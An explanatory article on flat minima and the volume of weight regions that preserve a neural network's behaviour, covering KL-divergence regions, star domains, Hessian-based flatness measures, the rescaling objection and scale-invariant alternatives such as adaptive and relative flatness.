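# Flat minima and the volume of weight regions that preserve a neural network's behaviour

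## Weights, loss and behaviour

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. Some slightly different settings of the weights produce almost the same behaviour. The trained network is in a flat minimum if the region of such settings around it is wide, and in a sharp minimum if the region is narrow. Researchers have studied the size of this region since the 1990s because networks in wide regions may do better on new examples, and because training may be more likely to end in a wide region than in a narrow one.

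The simplest networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (which also counts as a weight here), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. N is the number of weights. In the experiments in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), N ranges from 4,810, for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to about 31 million, for Pythia 31M, a very small language model.

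Weight space has one axis for each weight in a network. Each point in it is one complete network, and changing a single weight moves the point along that weight's axis.

The loss measures how badly the network at a given point in weight space does on the training examples. For networks that sort inputs into classes, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard loss, which is the average of −log p over the training set, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With natural logarithms, an example contributes 0.105 if its correct class gets probability 0.9, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01. Since the training examples stay fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, and one can picture it as a landscape with a height above every point of weight space.

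Gradient descent moves downhill on this landscape by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and taking a small step the opposite way. Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of computation because it requires a pass over every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random batch at each step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a typical batch size of 32 to 256 examples and traces the idea of SGD to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951. The batch gradient is right on average but noisy, so SGD jitters as it descends. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss, and training usually stops close to one.

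The aim of training is a low error on new examples of the same kind, called the test error. A network generalises well if its test error is low, but a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the neural network classified 92% of new images correctly and the linear model only 49%.

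The gap can be just as wide between two copies of the same network. Huang and colleagues trained two networks with identical architecture and starting weights to read photographed house numbers. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate batch of images. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but the normal network scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. So weight space contains solutions that fit the training set perfectly but do badly on new images, and ordinary training somehow misses them.

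### Many weight settings, one function

Different points of weight space need not be different functions. Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the output multiplies that unit's result by 2; for the second unit the two weights are −1 and 3. The network computes

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x),

which is 8 at x = 4 and 12 at x = −4. Now swap the two units, each with its own weights. The list (1, 2, −1, 3) becomes (−1, 3, 1, 2), a point about 3.2 units away in weight space, and the sum is the same sum with its terms in the other order. No input can tell the two networks apart.

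A layer of n units has n! such orderings (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), so a single layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹. The counts for different layers multiply, so a network has at least as many relabellings as the product of these factorials. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this count to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work.

Unlike swaps, some changes move a network along a continuous path without changing its behaviour. In the example, the first unit's weights 1 and 2 can be replaced by α and 2/α for any positive α, because the ReLU passes the factor α through and the output weight cancels it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys both kinds of transformation and describes their effect on the loss landscape. Discrete transformations such as swaps copy a minimum to separate places, while continuous ones such as rescaling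 extend it into a connected set on which the loss is exactly constant. A minimum in a network of this kind is therefore more often a curve or a higher-dimensional surface than a single point.

Redundancy also has simpler sources. A ReLU unit whose sum is negative for every input outputs zero, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels in their digit images were never used in the data on which they compared networks, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the outputs on that data. This redundancy is weaker than a swap, since the outputs would differ on an image that did use those pixels. Many other weight settings produce outputs that differ slightly on every input, and most of the research on flat minima is about these settings.

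### How far apart two networks behave

Comparing training losses is a poor way to tell whether two networks behave alike, as the house-number pair shows. A direct comparison puts their output probabilities side by side. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If one network gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the other gives q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence of the second from the first is

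KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a trained network classifies a picture as "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, and a slightly altered network gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. The table compares the original with several altered networks and lists the loss of each if the picture does show a cat.

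| Probability given to "cat" | Loss if "cat" is correct | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (original) | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.037 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 |

The network in the last row has a lower loss than the original but a large KL divergence from it, because it behaves differently. The KL formula does not include the correct label, so one can compute the divergence on unlabelled inputs, averaging over many of them. Scherlis and Belrose mostly count a network as close to the trained one if the average divergence is below 0.01 nats, slightly less than the divergence for a change from 0.90 to 0.85. The divergence also depends on the order of the two networks. Measured from the altered network with 0.8 to the original, it is 0.044 rather than 0.037.

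### Curvature and volume

Near a minimum, how fast the loss rises depends on the direction in which the weights move. This is described by the Hessian H, an N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. For a small displacement d from the minimum, the loss rises by approximately ½ dᵀHd.

With two weights that don't interact, the Hessian might give a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. A step of a along the first axis and b along the second then raises the loss by ½(100a² + b²). If a rise of 0.5 is tolerable, the first weight can move by 0.1 either way, or the second by 1. The acceptable region is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. When the weights interact, the ellipse lies at an angle to the weight axes. Its axes are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and along each one the region extends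 √(2ε/λ) from the centre, where ε is the tolerated rise and λ is the curvature in that direction (the eigenvalue). Along the rescaling path of the two-unit network, λ is zero, so the formula gives an infinite length. The approximation behind the formula holds only near the centre, but some regions do extend indefinitely.

The Hessian of the KL divergence from a trained network is called the Fisher information matrix. Scherlis and Belrose note that it is closely related to the Hessian of the loss. Both matrices are hard to write down for a large network, since with 31 million weights each would have about 10¹⁵ entries.

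The volume of an ellipse-like region is proportional to the product of its half-lengths, one for each of the N dimensions. Doubling every half-length multiplies the area of a two-dimensional region by 4, the volume of a three-dimensional region by 8, and the volume of a region in weight space by 2ᴺ. For the digit network with 4,810 weights, 2ᴺ is about 10¹⁴⁴⁸. Widening a region by just 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10²¹ in that network, and by a number with more than 14,000 digits in a network with 3.4 million weights.

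Comparisons of volume therefore use logarithms and count the orders of magnitude between two regions. Huang and colleagues note that the regions around good and bad minima do not look dramatically different in width in pictures of the landscape. Yet they estimate that, for the house-number networks, the good regions are at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume. In a network of 270,000 weights, a typical half-length only 9% greater would produce such a gap. The 10⁸⁹ orderings of a 64-unit layer account for only 89 orders of magnitude, which is negligible by comparison. Before training, the weights are drawn at random from a simple distribution. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that such a draw would land within 0.01 nats of the trained Pythia 31M at one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

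### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced the concept of a flat minimum in *Flat Minima*, defining it as a large connected region of weight space where every setting has similar small error. Their formal definition also requires the networks in the region to compute almost identical functions. They reasoned that weights in such a region need little precision and so can be described with fewer bits, and they took this to favour generalisation.

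Two claims have grown out of that work. The flat-minimum claim is that flatter minima generalise better. The volume hypothesis is that training finds the solutions it does mainly because they occupy more of weight space. The hypothesis has several versions, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), for instance, includes good generalisation in its version. Together, the two claims would explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data, since training would end in large regions and the networks in those regions would generalise well. They are still separate claims, because the first relates a region's shape to its test error, regardless of how the network was trained, while the second is about where training goes.

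A piece of bookkeeping from Scherlis and Belrose makes the point precisely. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B],

where P is the probability that training ends in the region, volume means the probability of drawing a point of the region before training, and density is how many times likelier training has made an average point of the region than it was at the start. Before the first step every density is 1 and only volume counts. In this form, the volume hypothesis is that the first term still outweighs the second when training is over. Test error appears nowhere in the equation.

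The flat-minimum claim could be true and the volume hypothesis false. This would happen if large regions generalise better, but SGD favours certain small ones so strongly that the density term outweighs the difference in volume. SGD might also favour flat regions because its noise shakes it out of narrow valleys, rather than because those regions have more volume. Pakman and colleagues describe a bias of this general sort, built into SGD, as the prevailing explanation of generalisation and the volume hypothesis as its rival.

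The opposite combination also occurs in practice. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) lists the two claims as separate assumptions. Its experiments trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on small fractions of it, then measured all the minima in the loss landscape defined by a small fraction. When the fraction was 60 examples, the networks trained on those 60 were in much larger regions than the networks trained on all 60,000, although both kinds fitted the 60. Training on the 60 examples had found the larger regions, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the networks in these larger, flatter regions reached only about 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for those in the smaller regions.

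The experiment rules out flatness as a sufficient guide to test error, but it does not refute every form of the flat-minimum claim. The better networks were trained on a thousand times as much data, and Fan and colleagues conclude that flat minima still do better than most sharp ones within a given landscape.

The reverse pattern also occurred. In separating points arranged in a spiral and in modular arithmetic, training on fairly large datasets sometimes ended in smaller regions than training on even more data did. The larger regions generalised better, as the flat-minimum claim predicts, but training with less data had apparently missed them. This may not contradict the volume hypothesis, which concerns the total volume of all solutions of a given kind, whereas flatness is a property of a single minimum. Many small regions can together have more volume than one large region, and measuring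 them one at a time would not reveal this.

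## Defining the region and its volume

Comparing the volumes around good and bad minima requires deciding where each region ends. Huang and colleagues counted the points with loss below 0.1 in a neighbourhood of the minimum, but did not say how far the neighbourhood reaches. If it covered all of weight space, the normal and the poisoned house-number networks would share one region, since both fit the training images, and their volumes could not be compared.

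One way to limit the neighbourhood is to require a connected region. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) took the largest connected set around the minimum on which the loss stays less than ε above its value at the minimum. They proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this set has infinite volume around every minimum unless all the weights in a layer are zero, so its volume can't be used to rank minima. They add that a similar proof covers ReLU networks in general.

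For example, a single ReLU unit with a positive input weight a and an output weight b computes ab·max(0, x). Suppose training gives a = 1 and b = 2, so the slope is 2, and any slope between 1.8 and 2.2 is acceptable. The region is a band around the curve ab = 2. At any given a the band is 0.4/a wide, so it narrows as a grows but never ends. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.92, and each further tenfold increase in a adds another 0.92.

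Scherlis and Belrose keep only the part of the region that one can reach from the trained network in a straight line. They call the trained weight setting the anchor, θ. A cost C measures how far a network departs from the performance or behaviour one wants to preserve, and the cost must stay below a cutoff ε. Their region S contains every point θ′ that satisfies this all along the line from the anchor:

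S = {θ′ : C(θ + t(θ′ − θ)) < ε for every t from 0 to 1}.

A set of this shape is a star domain, meaning it contains the whole line segment from the anchor to each of its points. The union of star domains with the same anchor is also a star domain, so there is always a largest one, which is S. The local volume of the anchor is μ(S), the size of S under a chosen measure μ, which can be ordinary volume or a probability distribution over weights.

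In the example, the weights (2, 1) give the same function as (1, 2), but halfway between them, at (1.5, 1.5), the slope is 2.25. The star domain around (1, 2) therefore excludes (2, 1) and the rest of the endless band, and its area is finite. Huang and colleagues' estimates also fit this definition. They measured the distance from the minimum, in random directions, at which the loss crosses 0.1, and Scherlis and Belrose show that this procedure measures a star domain.

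### Holding the loss or the outputs fixed

The cost can be the loss or the KL divergence from the anchor's outputs. The networks in a loss region do about as well as the anchor on labelled examples, but may give quite different answers on other inputs. A KL region contains networks whose outputs stay close to the anchor's, including its mistakes. If the anchor mistakes a cat for a dog, correcting that mistake increases a network's KL divergence and brings it closer to the cutoff. A KL region is therefore closer to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's requirement that the networks in a region compute almost identical functions.

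Because the KL divergence needs no labels, the inputs don't have to come from the training data. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI (Scherlis and Belrose's research group) tried both uniformly distributed inputs and inputs based on the training data, and saw no significant difference.

The KL divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, so the anchor is always a minimum of the cost, even if training has barely begun. The anchor may not be a minimum of the loss, because training can stop while some directions still lead downhill. A loss region would then include networks that have lower loss than the anchor and behave differently from it. A fixed loss cutoff may also leave no region to measure, because the anchor's own loss can exceed it. Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network,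 to a loss of 0.711 on the large ImageNet collection, far above Huang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.1. A suitable cutoff also depends on the task. Fan and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their tasks but 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are typically much smaller.

KL regions are also usually more compact than loss regions. Suppose again that the anchor gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat. A loss cutoff of 0.163 admits any probability from about 0.85 to 1, whereas a KL cutoff of 0.01 nats admits only those between about 0.85 and 0.94. The difference matters most when a network classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying all the weights of its last layer by a factor above 1 then raises its confidence in every correct answer. The loss keeps falling as the factor grows, so the loss region extends without limit in that direction, while the KL region ends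 where the KL divergence reaches the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose expect KL regions to be much more compact in general, but their experiments measure only KL regions.

A KL cutoff still limits only the average divergence over the chosen inputs. An average of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 1 nat on one input in a hundred if the outputs on the other ninety-nine do not change. With two possible answers, that is enough for a probability to fall from 0.9 to about 0.24. The average excludes inputs outside the chosen set, so a network in the region could behave very differently on them.

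### Infinite volume and the initialisation measure

The volume can still be infinite when the region is restricted to straight lines from the anchor. In Scherlis and Belrose's digit images, the weights attached to unused pixels can take any value without raising the cost, so the region extends forever along those weights' axes. Such a region has infinite volume however narrow it is in the other directions, and volume cannot show which of two such regions is larger.

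Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace ordinary volume with the initialisation measure, the probability distribution used to draw the weights before training. This distribution is often a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The local volume is then the probability that a random draw lands in S, so it cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a network has two weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first weight is unused. The second has a trained value of 1 and must stay within 0.1 of it to preserve the network's behaviour. The region is a strip 0.2 wide and infinitely long, so its ordinary area is infinite. Under the initialisation measure, the first weight contributes a factor of 1 because it can take any value, and the second contributes 0.048, the probability that it falls between 0.9 and 1.1. The local volume is therefore 0.048, and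 adding more unused weights would not change it.

The initialisation measure also makes the result depend on where the region is. If the second weight had a trained value of 3 instead of 1, a strip of the same width would have a probability of 0.0009, about 50 times less. A network with large weights can therefore have a smaller local volume than one with small weights, even if the same changes preserve the behaviour of both. Centring the bell curve on the anchor would avoid this, and EleutherAI notes that this is the practice for a related measure, the learning coefficient. But the result would no longer be the probability of drawing such a network before training.

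### What a star domain leaves out

As with the single ReLU unit, a star domain can miss minima from separate training runs that a curved path would reach. The loss is often high on the straight line between two such minima, but simple curved paths connect them at almost constant loss. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) credits this discovery to two groups in 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, a quadratic curve was enough to get around a high barrier.

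How much a star domain misses depends partly on how sharply such paths bend. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies the curves that transformations such as rescaling trace through weight space. If these curves bend only slightly, the loss stays close to its minimum on a nearly straight path between their ends. KL regions also lose points along rescaling curves, because the outputs are constant along the curve but not along the straight line between its ends. They lose less from the curved paths between separately trained networks, because most of each path would lie outside the KL region anyway if the two networks' outputs differ.

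Copies made by swapping units usually can't be reached either. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the point halfway between (1, 2, −1, 3) and its swapped copy (−1, 3, 1, 2) is (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5), where the network's output is zero for every input.

In larger networks, permuting the units of one network can sometimes lower the loss barrier between it and another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found permutations that removed the barrier entirely between two independently trained image networks. Sonthalia and colleagues report that this often fails in narrower networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss between two ordinary trained networks rose by 0.383 at its peak, and matching their units did not remove the rise.

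Sonthalia and colleagues also trained a "star model" to have low loss on the straight lines to 50 other networks, after permuting their units. On lines to networks not used in its training, the loss rose by only 0.078. With a loss cutoff of 0.1, the typical line from the star model would therefore stay inside the region, while the typical line from an ordinary network would leave it. They conjecture that all the solutions SGD can find form a star domain around such a model, if permutations are allowed. Scherlis and Belrose's definition does not depend on this conjecture, since it builds a star domain around any anchor. But the experiment suggests that two anchors in one connected region may have very different local volumes.

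### One anchor or every copy of a function

The local volume of an anchor is therefore smaller than the total volume of all the weight settings that behave like it. The part of the difference due to swapped copies of the anchor is easy to estimate. The initialisation measure usually treats the units of a layer alike, so every copy has the same local volume. If the copies' regions do not overlap, their combined volume is the local volume times the number of copies. Ainsworth and colleagues count 10³⁴⁹⁸ copies for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a larger image network. Transformers such as Pythia have such copies too, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that their attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, can be reordered in the same way.

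The rest of the total is much harder to estimate, because it includes the parts around bends and any unrelated weight settings that happen to give the same outputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) avoids the geometry by counting functions. It trains between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights and records how often each function appears. Two networks count as the same function if they assign the same labels to a set of test inputs. The count includes every copy, wherever it lies in weight space. However, it gives the probability of a function after training, whereas local volume is about weights drawn before training. Counting also works only for functions common enough to appear in the sample.

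### The probability of drawing Pythia 31M

The best-known local volume is Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M, a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). They used the initialisation measure and a cutoff of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence, which they measured on 20 texts from the Pile, a large text collection. The texts contain 10,926 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They compare the probability to that of picking one particular atom in the observable universe at random 4.5 million times in a row.

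The probability is so small mostly because there are so many weights. Spread evenly over 31 million of them, it amounts to roughly 1 in 400 billion per weight. Accounting for as many swapped copies as ResNet50 has would change the exponent by only 55,109 out of 360 million, which is too little to affect the rounded figure. If the volume follows the trend that Scherlis and Belrose found across cutoffs, allowing ten times as much divergence would raise the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude, but the exponent would still be around 345 million. The probability is estimated from random directions, which almost certainly makes it too small, by an unknown amount.

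The figure is not the probability that training produces Pythia 31M, because training does not draw weights at random until a good network appears. It is also lower than the probability of drawing a language model as good as Pythia, because the region would exclude a model that predicts text equally well but whose outputs differ from Pythia's by more than 0.01 nats on average. A measurement around one anchor cannot determine how much lower it is.

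Comparing the figure with a smaller network's would mostly show that Pythia has more weights. Comparing local volumes is more informative when the architecture, inputs, cutoff and measure are the same, for instance between two networks trained differently or between two stages of one network's training. Fan and colleagues also have a practical reason to compare only relative sizes within one architecture, since their absolute estimates almost always grow as they try more directions.

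## Measures of flatness and the effect of rescaling weights

One volume measurement by Fan and colleagues takes 50,000 passes over the dataset. Studies of flat minima more often use measures that need less computation, such as the curvature of the loss at the minimum or its average rise under small random changes to the weights. These measures depend on different features of the region, so they can rank the same two minima differently.

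### Curvature, noise and volume

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ, is the curvature in the steepest direction. A related measure, the worst-case rise, is the largest increase in loss within a distance ρ of the minimum. If the loss is quadratic in that region, the largest increase is along the steepest direction and equals ½ρ²λ. Neither measure then depends on the curvature in the other directions.

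The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. It determines the average rise in loss under random noise. Suppose each weight i shifts by an independent Gaussian amount dᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The loss then rises by about half the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all pairs of weights. The average of dᵢdⱼ is σ² if i and j are the same weight and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries remain:

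average rise ≈ (σ²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = (σ²/2) × trace of H.

Volume depends on the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. Multiplying the region's half-lengths √(2ε/λ) gives

volume = c × (2ε)^(N/2) / √(determinant of H),

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. For two networks with equally many weights and the same cutoff, only the determinants matter.

The table applies the formulas to two regions in three dimensions, one with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 and the other with a curvature of 1 in every direction.

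| Measure | Curvatures 100, 1, 0.01 | Curvatures 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Worst-case rise within 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Trace | 101.01 | 3 |
| Average rise for σ = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.015 |
| Determinant | 1 | 1 |
| Volume for ε = 0.5 | 4.19 | 4.19 |

The two regions have the same volume, although the first is 34 times sharper by the trace. If the first region's lowest curvature fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, its volume would grow tenfold while the trace fell by only 0.01%. Directions with very low curvature are common in practice. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) cites several studies in which a large share of a network's eigenvalues were at or near zero. The forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* concludes that the trace is a poor substitute for the determinant, and that most published measures of flatness and volume track the trace. Worst-case measures reflect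 volume even less well, because they give the largest eigenvalues more influence than the trace does.

The trace is popular because it is easy to estimate. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates both common measures, the largest eigenvalue and the trace, by multiplying the Hessian H by vectors without writing out the matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature, which gives the largest eigenvalue. Averaging vᵀHv over vectors v with random entries of +1 and −1 estimates the trace, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average, as they do under Gaussian noise.

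The determinant is harder to estimate, and a single zero eigenvalue makes it zero and the volume infinite. *Hessian and Basin volume* suggests adding to every eigenvalue a constant based on the spread of the initial weights and on weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). A direction with no curvature then has a half-length comparable to the spread of the initial weights, which roughly imitates the initialisation measure.

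All these formulas also assume that the loss is quadratic out to the edge of the region. *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (Jules, Brener and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a network of 900 weights that had learned to sort 300 random points into three classes. The researchers ran gradient descent with added random noise and measured the Hessian at the points it reached. The eigenvalues grew in proportion to the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise, whereas in a quadratic region they would have stayed constant. They attribute this growth to the loss rising exponentially towards the edge of the region, which makes the curvature rise too.

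The error in the quadratic estimate can be large. Suppose two training examples push a weight in opposite directions, and moving it by x changes the loss to e^(−10−x) + e^(−10+x). The curvature at the centre is about 0.00009, so the quadratic formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 at a distance of 47. The actual distance is 7.7. Measures that use finite steps avoid part of this problem, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that they can differ substantially from their infinitesimal versions in how well they explain test error.

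### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to curvature and noise measures. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its behaviour. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights with a product of 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs give the same function.

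At such a minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries 2. Its trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The determinant is zero at both points because the loss is constant along the curve of minima. One eigenvalue is therefore zero and the other equals the trace.

Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 on average at (1, 1) and by 1.0 at (10, 0.1). The worst-case rise within a distance of 0.1 is 0.021 at the first point and 1.0 at the second, because a step of that length from (10, 0.1) can set w₂ to zero, which makes the output zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same step in their general proof, shrinking one layer until the chosen radius includes the point where all of that layer's weights are zero. The highest loss within the radius is then at least that of the best network with a constant output.

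In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the first layer's curvatures by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Deeper networks can be rescaled in more ways. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make all the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer. Ignoring a few steep directions therefore doesn't help much. They could not find a similar problem with measuring the worst-case rise in loss within a random subspace of weight space.

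Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the example, the trace never falls below 4. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives lower bounds on sharpness that grow with depth for deep networks without ReLUs. For a chain of L single weights with the loss (w₁w₂…w_L − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at any minimum is at least 2L. The sharpness of a network's flattest rescaled copy is therefore a property of the network's function, though finding that copy requires a further search.

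*Flatness is a False Friend* argues that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the rescaling objection would apply equally to gradient descent, which works. This shows that a quantity can depend on scale and still be useful, for instance among networks whose layers all start at ordinary scales. But the flat-minimum claim is about test error, which is the same for all weight settings that compute the same function. A measure that differs between those settings cannot explain test error by itself, even if it correlates with test error among the networks that training produces.

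### What rescaling does to volume

Multiplying a layer of n₁ weights by α and dividing the next layer's n₂ weights by α scales n₁ axes of weight space by α and n₂ axes by 1/α. As Dinh and colleagues note, this multiplies ordinary volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). The transformation also keeps straight lines straight and leaves every output unchanged, so it maps the star domain around an anchor onto the star domain around the rescaled anchor. Local volume therefore changes by the same factor.

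When each layer has a single weight, n₁ and n₂ are both 1 and rescaling does not change the volume. Fan and colleagues found this by calculating the area of the star domain directly, and left open whether it holds in higher dimensions. By the formula above, it holds only if the two layers have the same number of weights.

For most layers, rescaling multiplies and divides different numbers of weights, so the ordinary volume changes. The standard MNIST network in Fan and colleagues' experiments takes images of 784 pixels and has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Rescaling its first layer multiplies 200,960 numbers by α, including the constants added in each unit, and divides the next layer's 32,768 weights by α. With α = 1.01 the ordinary volume grows by about 727 orders of magnitude, and with α = 2 by more than 50,000, although the function stays the same. For comparison, Huang and colleagues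 estimated a gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between good and bad minima in their house-number networks.

The initialisation measure also changes under rescaling. In the two-weight network, a cutoff of 0.01 requires w₁w₂ to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. The star domains around (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an area of 0.24. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of landing in the first star domain is about 1 in 90. The chance for the second is about 1 in 100 million, because all its points have w₁ above 4.4.

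### Measuring changes relative to the weights

Most corrections for rescaling measure each change in the weights relative to their size. In the two-weight network, random changes of about 10% to each weight raise the loss by 0.02 on average at every minimum, including (10, 0.1).

Filter normalisation, from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), rescales each filter's part of a random direction in weight space to the length of that filter in the trained network. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit. If one layer's weights are ten times as large, the changes to them are also ten times as large. Fan and colleagues scaled their random directions similarly in most of their experiments. When they skipped this step for MNIST, they found the same trends, but with more variation between runs.

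Filter normalisation cancels the rescaling of whole layers, but not always of single units. Suppose a filter has two weights, both equal to 1. If one unit in the previous layer is rescaled so that its output is ten times as large, the filter's first weight becomes 0.1 to compensate. The filter's length, which sets the size of the random changes to its weights, falls only from 1.41 to 1.00. A random change to the first weight therefore has about seven times as much effect as before. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports another problem, which is that the outputs of layers in some networks still change uncontrollably even though the changes to the weights remain in proportion to the weights.

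Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, repaired the worst-case rise instead. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes d that satisfy

(d₁/w₁)² + (d₂/w₂)² + … ≤ ρ².

At (1, 1), the weight changes that adaptive sharpness considers fill a circle of radius ρ. At (3, 1/3), they fill an ellipse with half-lengths 3ρ and ρ/3. Rescaling the weights maps each point in the circle to a point in the ellipse with the same loss, so the largest rise in loss is the same for both. Because every weight has its own scale, this also holds when only a single unit is rescaled. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, adaptive sharpness tracked the gap between training and test loss more closely than ordinary sharpness did.

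A weight of zero could not move under this rule, however much the loss depends on it. Kwon and colleagues therefore add a small constant to each weight's size, which makes the invariance only approximate. Adaptive sharpness is still a worst-case measure, so it gives little information about the many flat directions that contribute most to volume.

Relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced, multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. It applies to one layer at a time. If w_s is the list of weights feeding unit s of that layer, then

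relative flatness = sum over all pairs of units s and t of (w_s · w_t) × trace of H_st,

where H_st contains the second derivatives with respect to one weight from each of the two lists. A low value means a flat minimum. For the single weight w₂ in the example, the formula gives w₂² × 2w₁², which is 2 at every minimum.

The definition comes from a link between a layer's weights and its features, the numbers it receives as input. If a layer multiplies the features φ by the weights w, then changing w to w + wA has the same effect as changing φ to φ + Aφ, for any matrix A. Relative flatness therefore approximates how much the loss rises when the features of the training examples shift slightly and their labels stay the same. Petzka and colleagues use this to derive a connection between relative flatness and test error, assuming that the training examples represent the data well and that examples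 with nearly the same features have the same label.

Rescaling whole layers or most single units does not change relative flatness. Rescaling a unit that feeds directly into the chosen layer can change it, unless each feature is first rescaled by its variance. Measuring one layer leaves out the curvature in all the others. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends the measure to convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across an image. It also cites findings that relative flatness near the end of a network is related to the network's confidence.

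### A bound that depends on more than the function

Relative flatness is costly to compute for large networks. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, replace it with an upper bound that needs no second derivatives. For the last layer of a classifier and a single example, the bound is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W contains the last layer's weights, h its inputs and p the predicted probabilities, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In a paper from September 2026, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound can differ between networks with identical predictions.

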